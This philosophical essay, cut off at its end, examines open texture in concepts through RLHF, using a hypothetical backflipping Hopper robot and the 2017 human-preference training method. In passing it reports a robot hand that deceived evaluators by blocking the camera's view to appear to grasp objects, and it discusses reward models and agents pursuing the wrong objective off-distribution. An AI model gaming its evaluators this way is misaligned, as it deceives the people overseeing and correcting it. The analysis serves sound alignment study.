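# Open texture: whether a recognised concept covers behaviour its evaluators never imagined

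## How a backflip is taught by judgement alone

Open texture is the possibility of a case where neither people's use of a concept nor the other facts decide whether the concept applies. Many everyday concepts have open texture because people learn them from examples and seldom from definitions. This matters in practice in machine learning, where people train a system by judging examples of behaviour and the system then tries behaviour that nobody has judged. A simulated robot that learns to do backflips is a small example.

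The robot is the Hopper, a standard body for testing learning programs. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot. The figure moves by applying torque (turning force) at three hinges.

Suppose that at the end of a training run the Hopper springs backwards off its foot, turns half over and lands on the top of its torso. It then swings its leg so hard that its whole body leaves the floor again, turns through the remaining half circle and lands on its foot. It has gone over backwards once, been in the air and landed upright. But it took two jumps, with its torso on the floor in between, and the people who trained it had only pictured a single jump. Someone now has to decide whether this odd flip is a backflip.

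Although the movement is imaginary, the training method is real, and its details determine how much anyone told the machine about backflips.

### Choosing between two clips

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A designer has to write the rule that sets the reward. This is easy for a video game, which already keeps score. For cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write a good rule, and a rough one tends to produce behaviour that earns the reward without doing the job.

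Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind got rid of the written rule in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Other researchers had already trained simpler systems on human ratings and comparisons, but this team made the approach work with deep neural networks and much harder tasks. The method as people use it today comes from their paper.

Three processes run side by side. In the first, a neural network called the policy takes in the state of the agent's body and outputs torques for its hinges. In the second, the software cuts pairs of short clips from the agent's recent movements and shows them to an evaluator, a person who judges the agent's behaviour. The evaluator picks the clip that is closer to a backflip. The third fits a separate network, the reward model, to these choices so that it can score any behaviour. Reinforcement learning then changes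 the policy to raise that score, the agent moves differently, and the evaluator gets new clips to compare. Reinforcement learning is the optimizer here, the process that searches for high-scoring behaviour. Other processes, such as evolution, can also be optimizers.

Clips in the paper last between one and two seconds, and 1.5 seconds in the simulated robot tasks, so a clip can begin or end in the middle of a flip. The evaluator compares two clips and can answer left, right, tie, or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, while a "can't tell" is left out of the data. An evaluator who didn't know what to make of a strange flip could therefore answer "can't tell", and the reward model would learn nothing from that comparison.

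With the settings that Christiano and colleagues list for their simulated robots, a quarter of all comparisons are made at the start, between clips from an untrained policy. The figure only flails at this stage, so neither clip shows anything like a backflip. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) therefore describe the evaluator's task as selecting the clip that best shows steps towards the goal.

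To choose which pairs the evaluator would see, the team trained three reward models at once on slightly different selections of the data, drew ten times more candidate pairs than they needed, and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation to asking the most informative question, and it made results worse in some of their tasks.

### From choices to scores

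A choice between two clips is a single bit of information, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. In words: the chance that the evaluator prefers one clip to another depends on how far its total score exceeds the other's. In symbols,

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

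Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $\hat{r}$ is the score the reward model gives that step. Each sum adds the scores over a whole clip. If the totals are equal, the formula gives each clip an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring clip a 73 per cent chance, two points 88 per cent, and three points 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings likewise predicts who will win.

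The scores aren't known in advance, so training infers them from the evaluator's choices using the formula, adjusting the reward model until those choices are as probable as possible. To allow for human error, the team assumed that one answer in ten is random, with either choice equally likely. Without this assumption, one accidental answer on an easy pair would pull the scores a long way in the wrong direction.

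As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only differences between scores matter in the formula, so adding the same constant to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no threshold above which a movement is a backflip. During training, the evaluator was asked only which movement was more like a backflip, never whether the odd flip was one. The reward model can likewise only rank the odd flip against other movements, above a stumble and perhaps below a clean jump.

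### Nine hundred comparisons

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, the Hopper could consistently flip over backwards, land upright and do it again. According to OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent meanwhile went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, running much faster than real time. Each comparison showed two clips of a second and a half each, so the evaluator saw 45 minutes of film, or about one per cent of what the agent did. The reward model scored the rest on its own.

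Two things limit what one can conclude from the result. First, there is no independent measure of success, because the exercise was meant to teach a behaviour that had no score. The evidence is a video in which viewers recognise backflips. Second, the feedback came from the paper's own authors, who knew both what they wanted and how the system worked. In the experiments on standard tasks, paid contractors judged the clips using written guidance. For the Hopper's usual task of moving along, they were told to prefer the clip in which the centre of the robot moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. The paper prints no such guide for the backflip, which the authors judged by what looked like a backflip. That makes it the better example of teaching by judgement alone, but leaves open how well a different evaluator would have agreed with them.

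### The same flip as a formula

OpenAI's staff also tried the traditional way. They spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and they published it. In ordinary notation it is

$$\text{reward} = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{effort} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

where "effort" stands for a term that the original code labels vel_act. The Farama Foundation's list of the Hopper's sensor readings makes it possible to decode each part:

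| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| backroll | how fast the torso is spinning backwards |
| height | how high the torso is above the floor |
| effort | torque times turning speed, added up over the three hinges: roughly, how hard the joints are driving the movement |
| backslide | how fast the body is travelling backwards |

The first term, backward spin, multiplies the rest. A Hopper that does not spin gets no reward, however high it jumps, and one that spins forwards normally loses reward. The other terms increase the reward for spinning backwards. A torso turning backwards at 5 radians a second, at its starting height of 1.25 metres and with no effort or backslide, gets about 6.9 per step. The same spin at 2 metres gets 8. The formula therefore gives more reward for fast backward rotation when the body is high up and drifting back and the joints are working hard.

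The optimizer found a backflip that way too. OpenAI judged it "a lot less elegant" than the one that came from human feedback, and showed two animations side by side without further explanation. A possible reason is that the formula has no term for a clean take-off, the shape of the body in the air, or the landing. Landing matters only indirectly, because a Hopper that ends up in a heap cannot keep spinning. An evaluator comparing clips can consider all these things at once without having listed them.

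The odd flip would probably score quite well under the written formula, because it contains a full turn backwards and a lot of hard work at the joints. Touching the floor halfway would reduce its height and speed somewhat, but the formula has no deduction for the touch itself. Someone could add one, but they would first have to think of the case and decide that the halfway landing is a fault.

### Recognising and articulating

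The difference between the two hours and the one hour reflects a familiar gap between recognising a backflip and articulating the concept. Articulating it means stating what makes something a backflip, in words or symbols that a person or machine unable to recognise one could apply. People can recognise a backflip when they see one far more reliably than they can do this. Recto, discussing Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, answers the question of what it means to do a backflip with "I'm not sure, but I know it when I see it."

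A gymnast can show another person how to do a backflip, but the Hopper has one leg and three hinges, so nobody can show it which torques to apply. Christiano and colleagues had tasks of this sort in mind, where people can recognise the behaviour they want and perhaps do nothing more. In a passage that Recto quotes, Christian suggests to the researchers that one might replace "backflip" with something even harder to define, such as "helpfulness" or "kindness", and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, answers that this is the whole point.

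Something close to that replacement has since happened. Lambert traces the method from the 2017 experiments to its first use on language models in 2019, and then to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which learned from people's preferences between written answers. The method is now one of several stages in training such models.

The method still involves some articulation, though, because the reward model is also a formula. For the Hopper it is a small network with two layers of 64 units. It takes the same kind of sensor readings and torques as the handwritten function, but has about five thousand fitted numbers where OpenAI's staff chose four. No person wrote it or could easily read it, but it is just as definite and gives a score to any movement. The evaluator made about 900 choices, and the fitting procedure determined how to score movements between and beyond those the evaluator compared.

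A movement is off-distribution when it is unlike the examples that people judged or that the system trained on. The odd flip is off-distribution because no clip showed a turn in two jumps. The reward model will score it anyway, and Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a model can overestimate rewards when it has to estimate them where it has had no feedback, as happened when they stopped the feedback early. Christian describes the same hazard for rewards that people write themselves. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *#92* (Wiblin and Harris 2021), he remarks that a reward function may contain an ambiguity that didn't matter in the situations its designer had in mind but becomes pressing outside them.

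Christian's remedy is for the system to stop and ask what the person wants. Sometimes that is enough. OpenAI reports that a robot meant to grasp objects instead held its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it was grasping. OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture to help them judge depth, and the problem went away. The evaluators had missed the fact that the hand was holding nothing, which anyone with a clear view would have recognised.

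An evaluator can replay the odd flip in slow motion, measure every joint angle and time the torso's contact with the floor to the millisecond, missing nothing, and still not know whether to call it a backflip. In philosophy, a concept's extension is everything to which it correctly applies, including things nobody has encountered yet. The evaluator's choices and the reward model's scores are responses to particular movements, and they are supposed to be right or wrong depending on the extension of "backflip". What determines whether the odd flip belongs to that extension?

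## What open texture is and what it is not

Perhaps nothing settles whether a concept covers a case that its users never imagined. Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher teaching at Oxford, argued in 1945 that such cases could arise for most of the concepts people apply to the physical world. He called this *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts, and his colleague William Kneale suggested "open texture" as the English term. Waismann's paper, *Verifiability* (reprinted as Waismann 1968), attacks a theory of meaning that few philosophers still hold, but its examples are still used.

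### A giant cat and a strange kind of gold

Waismann had belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who held that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. On a strict version of this view, "There is a cat next door" means only a list of the experiences someone would have if they went next door to check. Waismann asked how long the list would have to be. Someone could look at the animal, pat it and get it to purr. Suppose it passed all these tests and then grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life in conditions where ordinary cats stay dead. Someone might call it a cat with extraordinary properties, or a new species. The list would not mention gigantic growth, because nobody had ever needed to rule it out.

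Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* (2020) collects other examples from the paper. In one, a friend disappears as someone goes to shake his hand, and a few seconds later he is back and solid to the touch. In another, a being looks, talks and behaves like a man but is only one span (about nine inches) tall.

Gold seems more precisely defined, since chemists can identify it by its spectrum, the pattern of lines in the light it gives off. Waismann imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, but emitted a new sort of radiation. When others objected that such things do not happen, he replied that they might, and that this possibility was enough for his argument. People define gold to distinguish it from the metals and alloys they come across, and they set no limits on the concept in other directions. Many philosophers now answer that the metal's inner nature sets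 those limits.

There is also a general argument, which *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) sets out in two steps. First, people cannot conclusively verify a statement about a cat because they have no complete definition of "cat". Second, they have no complete definition because they can never completely describe a real thing. There is always another detail to add about the animal, and no definition can provide for all of them in advance. Waismann thought triangles were different because the description of a triangle is complete once someone has given its three sides.

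### The definition, and a word made to have a gap

Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, detach the idea from the quarrel about verification. On their definition, a predicate $P$ has open texture if there could be an object $a$ for which neither the established use of $P$ nor the non-linguistic facts determine that $P$ applies, and nothing determines that it fails to apply. In symbols,

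$$\Diamond\,\exists a\,\big(\neg D(Pa) \wedge \neg D(\neg Pa)\big)$$

where $\Diamond$ means "it is possible that" and $D$ means "use and the other facts determine that". An object of this kind, actual or imagined, is an unsettled case.

Because the definition requires only a possible case (the $\Diamond$), "backflip" could have open texture even if every flip so far has been clear. "Use" covers everything speakers have said or done with the word, including any attempts to define it. The definition concerns what determines whether the word applies, regardless of whether anyone can find out.

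A meaningful word can leave a case undecided. The philosopher Scott Soames invented the word "smidget" to show how, and defends the example in his *Reply to Anil Gupta, Matthew McGrath, Jamie Tappenden and Timothy Williamson* (Soames 2002). Suppose one rule applies the word to adults under four feet tall and a separate rule withholds it from adults over five feet tall. Neither rule covers Charlie, who is four foot six, and measuring him again would not help. The word is still usable, because anyone who knows the rules can decide without hesitation, for most adults, whether the word applies.

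In *Comments on Soames' Understanding Truth*, Tappenden (2002) defines "smidget" by group instead of height. Everyone in group A is a smidget, nobody in group B is, and the definition leaves everyone else undecided. He distinguishes leaving a person's status undecided from deciding that it is indeterminate. If the inventors of "smidget" had declared Charlie neither a smidget nor a non-smidget, they would have ruled on him. They made no ruling, so speakers who later have a reason to classify him remain free to do so.

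"Smidget" is a simplified example because its inventor deliberately left a gap in its definition and knows where it is, whereas any gap in "backflip" is unintended.

### Which concepts have it

Vecht (2020), in *Open texture clarified*, gives three definitions of open texture and argues that they are equivalent. The plainest is that a concept has open texture if it is not fully defined with regard to unexpected questions.

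Another of the three uses analytic sentences, which are true because of what their words mean, such as "a vixen is a female fox". A concept has open texture if the set of analytic sentences about it can change. Suppose somebody asks an unexpected question, such as whether a backflip may take two jumps, and people settle on no. From then on "a backflip takes a single jump" is true by the meaning of the word, which it wasn't before. This change was possible only because the concept didn't already answer every question.

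On Vecht's remaining definition, a concept has open texture if its definition is not algebraic. An algebraic definition specifies certain relations, and the concept covers anything that stands in them. In *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, Shapiro (2025) gives the example of a polyhedron, defined simply as a collection of things called vertices, edges and faces that are related in specified ways. Nothing else about those things matters, so a further detail about them cannot raise doubt about whether they form a polyhedron. Vecht concludes that every concept without such a mathematical definition has open texture. Waismann had claimed open texture only for most empirical concepts, and had exempted all of mathematics.

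The history of the polyhedron counts against that exemption. A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler proposed that a polyhedron's number of corners, minus its number of edges, plus its number of faces, is always 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, so either Euler's rule is false or the hollow cube is not a polyhedron.

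Shapiro, drawing on Imre Lakatos's reconstruction of the episode, describes several responses. One was to dismiss such shapes as monsters that were never really polyhedra. Others were to restrict the rule to well-behaved solids or to look for a more general rule that covered both kinds. He thinks that before anyone chose, it was not determinate whether the awkward shapes counted as polyhedra, although people had been proving theorems about polyhedra since antiquity. Even "triangle" is not obviously free of open texture, because it may be unclear what counts as a straight side on a surface whose curvature varies.

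So exemption from open texture seems to depend on having a certain kind of definition, which a mathematical concept may take centuries to acquire. In *Open Texture and Mathematics*, Shapiro and Roberts (2021) link mathematics' resistance to open texture with its emphasis on proof and rigour.

Someone could do the same for backflips, by defining one as at least 360 degrees of backward rotation between leaving the floor and next touching it. The odd flip would then not count, because it makes only half a turn in each jump. But the people who trained the Hopper did not use that definition, so the concept it defines may not be the one they had. Shapiro, following Waismann, doubts that there is a definite answer to whether a rigorous concept is the same as the looser one it replaced.

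### Vagueness, ambiguity and family resemblance

A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary along a familiar scale. If a hundred men stand in a row, each a few millimetres shorter than the last, the first may be tall and the last not, but there is no obvious place to divide the row. Waismann's examples are "heap" and "pink". He thought that a more accurate rule could remedy vagueness but that no rule could remedy open texture. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate how a rule can fix vagueness by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. To write that rule, people have to know that height is what needs a limit. Open texture concerns cases nobody foresaw, such as a cat coming back from the dead, so nobody knew that the word "cat" needed a rule for them.

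They also quote an example from Simon Blackburn's philosophical dictionary. "Mother" is not a vague word, and for most of history it hardly needed explaining. Then medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. More exact measurement would not settle which of them is the real mother, and Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask, since the word is not adapted to these circumstances.

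All the same, the line between vagueness and open texture is not very firm. Shapiro admits that the standard definition may fail to separate them, because on some theories the use of "tall" and the facts also leave it undecided whether a borderline man is tall. He suggests instead that open-textured cases typically come "out of the blue", and he remarks that the term "open texture" is itself subject to open texture. That seems about right. If borderline cases are gaps at all, the difference depends more on what people could have foreseen than on the nature of the gap. The difference still matters in practice, because someone who foresees a borderline case can ask for a ruling before training starts.

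Ambiguity is easier to distinguish from open texture. An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, as "bank" does, and *Vague So Untrue* points out that the intentions of speaker and audience usually resolve it. "Backflip" is ambiguous too, since Australian newspapers use it for a politician's change of policy, but people training a simulated robot already know which meaning is intended. Asking an evaluator which sense they meant doesn't settle whether the unusual flip counts, because they had only one sense in mind and that sense doesn't decide the case. An open-textured word can become ambiguous, though. Shapiro and Roberts observe that when people meet new cases, some may start to apply the word to them while others don't, so that the word ends up with two meanings.

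The idea of family resemblance comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, a friend whose ideas Waismann spent years explaining. The members of some categories share no single defining feature and are connected by overlapping similarities, like relatives in a photograph. In Zeifert's example, most birds fly, but ostriches don't, and kiwis lack the usual wings and feathers. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued from experiments in the 1970s that people often sort things by their similarity to a best example, which for birds might be a robin. A penguin is a poor example of a bird but is definitely a bird, so being far from the best example isn't enough to make a case unsettled. Nor does a concept need a family-like structure to have open texture, since all the gold in Waismann's example shares a characteristic spectrum.

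### Unknown, mistaken or undecided

The most troublesome distinction is between a question with no answer and one whose answer nobody knows. Waismann mentions Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody can verify it by checking the numbers one at a time, because there are infinitely many. But the concepts of an even number and a prime are clear, and each number either is such a sum or isn't. Any difficulty in verifying the conjecture therefore has nothing to do with open texture.

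*The Possibility of Partial Definition* (Soames 2023) describes the opposite situation in a thought experiment. Islanders with no common language invent the word "bluege". They point to all the blue things on the island and stipulate that these are bluege and that everything else there, including the green things, is not. A few shades between blue and green don't occur on the island, and nobody notices that the word has no rule for them. One of these shades is exactly in the middle, four barely visible steps from both the nearest bluege thing and the nearest green one. Someone who knew every relevant fact, including facts about the light, the islanders' eyes and the whole history of the word, would have as much reason to call it bluege as not. Soames argues that if even this person has no reason to prefer one answer, people who know less can't know the answer either.

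This suggests a test for the odd flip, which is whether we would still be unsure that the concept applies if we knew all the facts. We would not be unsure about the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, because the evaluators were mistaken about what happened. Disagreement is a less reliable guide, since people can disagree about a movement because one of them has overlooked something, or agree about an unsettled case because they share the same habits.

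Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticises Waismann for not properly distinguishing points about meaning from points about knowledge, and the story of the cat supports this criticism. Waismann first asks whether one can be certain that there is a cat next door, which is a question about evidence. He then asks what one should say if the animal grew enormous, which is a question about the concept. If the purring animal turns out to be a very good machine, the verification has failed, but it is still clear that "cat" does not apply, because a machine is not a cat. The fact that one can always learn more about a thing does not imply that a concept leaves anything open. The general argument from incomplete description is therefore weaker than the examples, in which one adds the new detail and still doesn't know whether the concept applies.

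Shapiro and Roberts had already advised readers not to rely much on the language of verification, and their definition does not mention knowledge. This preserves the idea of open texture but more or less concedes the criticism of the paper. Ben-Yami also objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries. That would be a serious limitation for backflips, which people mostly learn and teach without definitions, but the "established use" in the later account can include pointing at examples.

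#### Could there be a hidden answer?

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. They hold that there is an exact height at which men start to be tall, and that it is fixed by how people use the word "tall", though in a way too complicated to trace. Likewise, the odd flip either is a backflip or isn't, even if we don't know which. One attraction of this view is that it keeps ordinary logic, since every statement is either true or false.

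Soames thinks the location of such a boundary would be arbitrary, and he finds it unclear what could have put it there. Williamson replies, in a passage Soames quotes, that Soames's own view also has a hidden boundary, between cases where a word applies and cases where it is undefined. If we have to accept a hidden boundary anyway, it would be simpler to put it between true and false.

Soames replies that every theory needs the lines he draws, and that the epistemicist needs one more. In conversation, people can stretch "looks green" to cover a doubtful car, and if their hearers go along, it counts as looking green for the time being. They can't stretch it to cover a bright red car. So any theory has to recognise that, under the shared rules, some things count as looking green in every conversation and some in none. Soames needs no further lines, but an epistemicist must add one between these,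 even when two people are chatting about a passing car and have set no standard.

This favours Soames but does not refute epistemicism, because the edges of his two groups are also hard to find. Epistemicism looks less plausible when there is no scale. We know roughly where a boundary for tallness would have to be, but with the resurrected cat the epistemicist can only assert that one of the two answers is correct. An evaluator would gain little from that assertion, since epistemicists do not expect anyone to discover the answer in such cases.

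#### Could the answer simply be no?

A blunter objection is that whatever fails to qualify as a backflip is not a backflip, so if nothing makes the odd flip a backflip, it isn't one and there is no gap. Michael Glanzberg makes a general argument of this sort, which Soames tries to rebut. Glanzberg says that the purpose of an assertion is to state something true, so an assertion either achieves this purpose or fails, and if it fails it is false.

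Soames bases his reply on a principle from Williamson, his opponent on the other question, that one has to know something to assert it properly. Someone who says flatly that a lottery ticket will lose asserts it improperly, even if the ticket does lose, because the odds alone don't give knowledge. An assertion can therefore be improper without being false. Calling the middle shade "bluege" or "not bluege" is improper because nobody could know either claim to be true.

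Some concepts do work as the objection supposes. In chess, a move that the rules don't permit is illegal, even if no rule specifically forbids it. But the islanders learned from examples both what is bluege and what isn't. "Backflip" seems closer to "bluege" than to "legal chess move", because people learn to exclude rolls, stumbles and forward flips by seeing them, and nobody has told them to exclude everything else.

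### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers know the phrase "open texture" from H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart says general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases that share some features with the standard case and lack others.

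Zeifert points out that Hart's cases, such as the roller skate, are ordinary and easy to foresee, while Waismann's are mostly bizarre. Hart starts with a word in a rule and asks what it covers, whereas Waismann starts with a thing and asks what to call it. Waismann wants to describe the world, but Hart wants to tell people what to do, which is why a debatable case in Hart's sense leaves a judge some discretion.

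Zeifert regards the difference between Waismann's open texture and Hart's as one of degree, and notes that Waismann's own examples include the word "intelligent", which involves no bizarre scenario. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that the two describe different phenomena, and that Hart's is closer to ordinary vagueness in law. Thornton partly blames the translation, because the German phrase attributes porosity to concepts, while "open texture" leaves out what has the texture, which made it easy to start attributing it to laws.

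Thornton seems right that the legal problem has an additional element, because whether to stop a child on roller skates depends partly on the ban's purpose. Outside the park, hardly anyone needs to know whether a skate is a vehicle. But the definition in Shapiro and Roberts does not require a case to be bizarre, so some of Hart's examples could meet it. The evaluators of the Hopper are in both situations. Like a park keeper, they have an instruction with a general word in it, and the optimizer may produce something much stranger than a roller skate.

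### Eight flips

The table applies these distinctions to eight imaginary movements. Two need a robot with a different body, because the Hopper has no hands and moves only in two dimensions.

| Movement | Why someone might hesitate | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| The Hopper goes over in one jump with its leg stuck out stiffly | Nobody has seen that shape before | Settled: a backflip |
| The Hopper rolls over backwards along the floor | It makes a full turn | Settled: not a backflip |
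| The Hopper lands thirty degrees short and hops to straighten up | How much of a turn is enough? | Vague |
| A robot with arms goes over backwards by way of its hands | Some people call this a backflip, others only a handspring | Ambiguous |
| The clip stops while the Hopper is upside down in the air | The landing is missing | Unknown |
| A robot lying on its side spins on the floor under an overhead camera | On screen it looks like a somersault seen from the side | Settled: not a backflip, but easy to mistake for one |
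| The Hopper makes half a turn, lands on its torso and jumps again to finish | It goes over once, but in two flights | Probably unsettled |
| The body comes apart in the air, both halves turn over, and they rejoin before landing | Is it one body doing one flip? | Unsettled |

The stiff-legged flip is off-distribution but still easy to classify, so novelty alone doesn't make a case unsettled. The roll is easy too, because people tell a flip from a roll by whether the body leaves the floor. The evaluators could settle the flip that lands short by agreeing on a minimum angle, which they could have done before training began. To classify the interrupted clip, they need the rest of the recording.

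The clearest unsettled case is a body that splits in two in mid-air. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that open texture often becomes visible when something people took for granted stops being true, as happened with "mother". People judging backflips could always assume that the body would stay in one piece until it landed. If the robot split, we could know the path of each half to the millimetre and still be unsure whether the robot did a backflip, each half did one, or there was no backflip at all. This flip would need a different simulator, because the Hopper's own software describes its body by the angles of its hinges and cannot represent a separation, but the definition of open texture requires only that such a case be possible.

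A gymnast whose hat flies off during a backflip and lands back on her head has still done a backflip, so someone might object that coming apart is irrelevant. Between the hat and half the body, one could arrange a series of detachable parts, with no obvious point at which to stop calling the movement a backflip. The unsettled case then begins to look vague. Yet nobody would have thought of that scale before imagining the case, which may be what Waismann meant when he described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness.

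The flip in two jumps is less certain, because a gymnast has a good argument that it is not a backflip. In gymnastics, touching the floor with the hands halfway over distinguishes a back handspring from a back somersault, and touching it with the torso looks like the same fault or a worse one. But the Hopper has no hands, and the people who trained it were judging by eye, not by the rules of gymnastics. If established use includes what gymnasts say, the answer may well be no already. If it includes only what the evaluators had seen and judged, the answer is unsettled unless those examples somehow extend to this flip.

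## Why the judged examples leave the new case open

None of the 900 comparisons used to train the Hopper's backflip showed a flip done in two jumps. Perhaps the evaluators' concept already includes or excludes such a flip, and the comparisons just never revealed which. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several rules fit the same examples but classify other cases differently. Or perhaps the concept has open texture, and it neither includes nor excludes the flip.

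Suppose two teams each train a Hopper. One team consists of retired gymnasts, who would reject the odd flip because the torso touches the floor halfway through. The other team has only an ordinary eye for backflips, and even if its members knew everything about the odd flip, they would have as much reason to accept it as to reject it. Both teams watch the same 900 pairs of clips and give the same labels. Their stored records are then identical, since each record consists of two clips and a label. If training also starts from the same random numbers, the two reward models are identical too.

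Suppose both models give the odd flip a high score. For the gymnasts this is a mistake, but for the other team it is neither a mistake nor a success. Nobody could tell from the records which team produced them, because neither team ever saw a movement on which the two teams would have differed.

More careful labelling would not help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even if the labels are always correct, a system may learn to predict the label a person would give instead of the correct one. The two can differ in new cases, for instance when a robot spinning on the floor looks from above as if it is doing a somersault. The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same behaviour is best for both throughout training, and proves that many training methods then risk producing an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.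 This result assumes that the intended objective has a definite value in the new situation, but with open texture it does not.

### Rotation and height

Two reward models can fit the same verdicts and still disagree about a new clip. Suppose only two features of a clip matter: $r$, the fraction of a full backward turn that the Hopper completes, and $h$, its height as a fraction of a good jump's height. Across the judged clips, $r$ and $h$ rise together. A motionless Hopper has $r = h = 0$, a feeble attempt might have 0.5 for both, and a full backflip has $r = h = 1$.

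One reward model gives each clip a score of $4r$ and another gives it $4h$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, only the difference between two scores matters. A full backflip leads a motionless Hopper by four points in both models, so both predict that an evaluator will prefer it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.982$$

They also agree on every other judged pair, but they differ on whether an evaluator would prefer a full turn rolled along the floor ($r = 1$, $h = 0$) to a plain jump ($r = 0$, $h = 1$). The model that scores rotation gives this a probability of 0.982, and the model that scores height gives it 0.018. The table adds two more rules that fit the judged clips equally well.

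| Score | Backflip preferred to standing still | Roll preferred to plain jump | Roll preferred to standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4r$ | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| $4h$ | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.500 |
| $2r + 2h$ | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| 4 × the smaller of $r$ and $h$ | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Every judged clip has $r = h$, so any score $ar + bh$ with $a + b = 4$ fits, and there are infinitely many such scores. The prediction for the roll against the jump depends on $a - b$, which clips of this sort cannot determine, whether there are nine hundred or nine million.

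Some of these rules are plainly wrong about backflips. The first gives a roll on the floor the same score as a perfect backflip, and the second does the same for a plain jump. Anyone who can recognise a backflip would correct both mistakes if shown the clips. But there may be no right answer about whether the roll or the jump is *closer* to a backflip, because each has one of the ingredients and lacks the other. So the same pair of numbers, 0.982 and 0.018, can come from models that differ on a question with a settled answer or on one with no answer.

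Christiano and colleagues partly addressed underdetermination by sending evaluators the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most. The roll against the jump would be an excellent candidate, but the software can show only movements the agent has already made. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. Human error cannot explain this result, because an automatic judge with access to the real score supplied the comparisons. The score determined what counted as good play, but accurate verdicts on early play had conveyed only part of that standard.

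### What training does with "can't tell"

The 2017 method gives evaluators two buttons besides left and right, but neither lets them pass on to the reward model their view that a comparison has no answer.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty called the loss. For one comparison it is

$$L = -\mu \log \hat{P} - (1-\mu)\log(1-\hat{P})$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers the first clip. The label $\mu$ is 1 if they chose that clip, 0 if they chose the other, and ½ if they pressed "tie". After a tie the loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when $\hat{P}$ is ½, which means that the two clips have equal scores. A four-point gap would raise it to about 2.02. Training therefore pushes the scores together.

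A split vote has the same effect as a tie. If five evaluators choose the left clip and five choose the right, the losses for their votes add up to ten times the loss for one tie, so the total is also lowest when the two clips' scores are equal. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the evaluators found two flips equally good, disagreed firmly about them, or guessed because they had no reason to prefer either.

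The guide for the paid contractors told them to press "can't tell" if they did not understand what was going on or found a clip hard to evaluate, but to use it as little as possible. Pressing it drops the pair from the data. One of the guide's examples is a pendulum that has gone off the side of the screen. An evaluator who saw the odd flip clearly but didn't know what to call it would have to press the same button as someone who couldn't see the pendulum. If they took the request to avoid that button seriously, they might press "tie" instead, and the reward model would treat the odd flip and the other clip as equally good.

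When a comparison is dropped, the reward model still scores the odd flip based on the remaining comparisons. Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores to make their average zero, so a score of zero means that a movement is average, not that its score is undecided.

Christiano and colleagues averaged the scores of several reward models to train the agent, but someone could also keep the spread of those scores. A wide spread would be a useful warning of underdetermination but an unreliable test for open texture. The scores can differ widely for a roll on the floor, which is definitely not a backflip, and can be close together for an unsettled case if the models share the same tendencies in how they fit data.

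### How a learner picks a rule

Many rules fit the examples, so something else has to select one. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. It can come from the shape of a network, its starting weights, the procedure that adjusts them or a penalty the designers added.

The 2017 method penalises large weights by adding up their squares. Among rules of the form $ar + bh$, $4r$ and $4h$ each have a penalty of 16, while $2r + 2h$ has a penalty of 8. A learner with this bias will therefore learn $2r + 2h$ and predict a 50 per cent chance for the roll against the jump.

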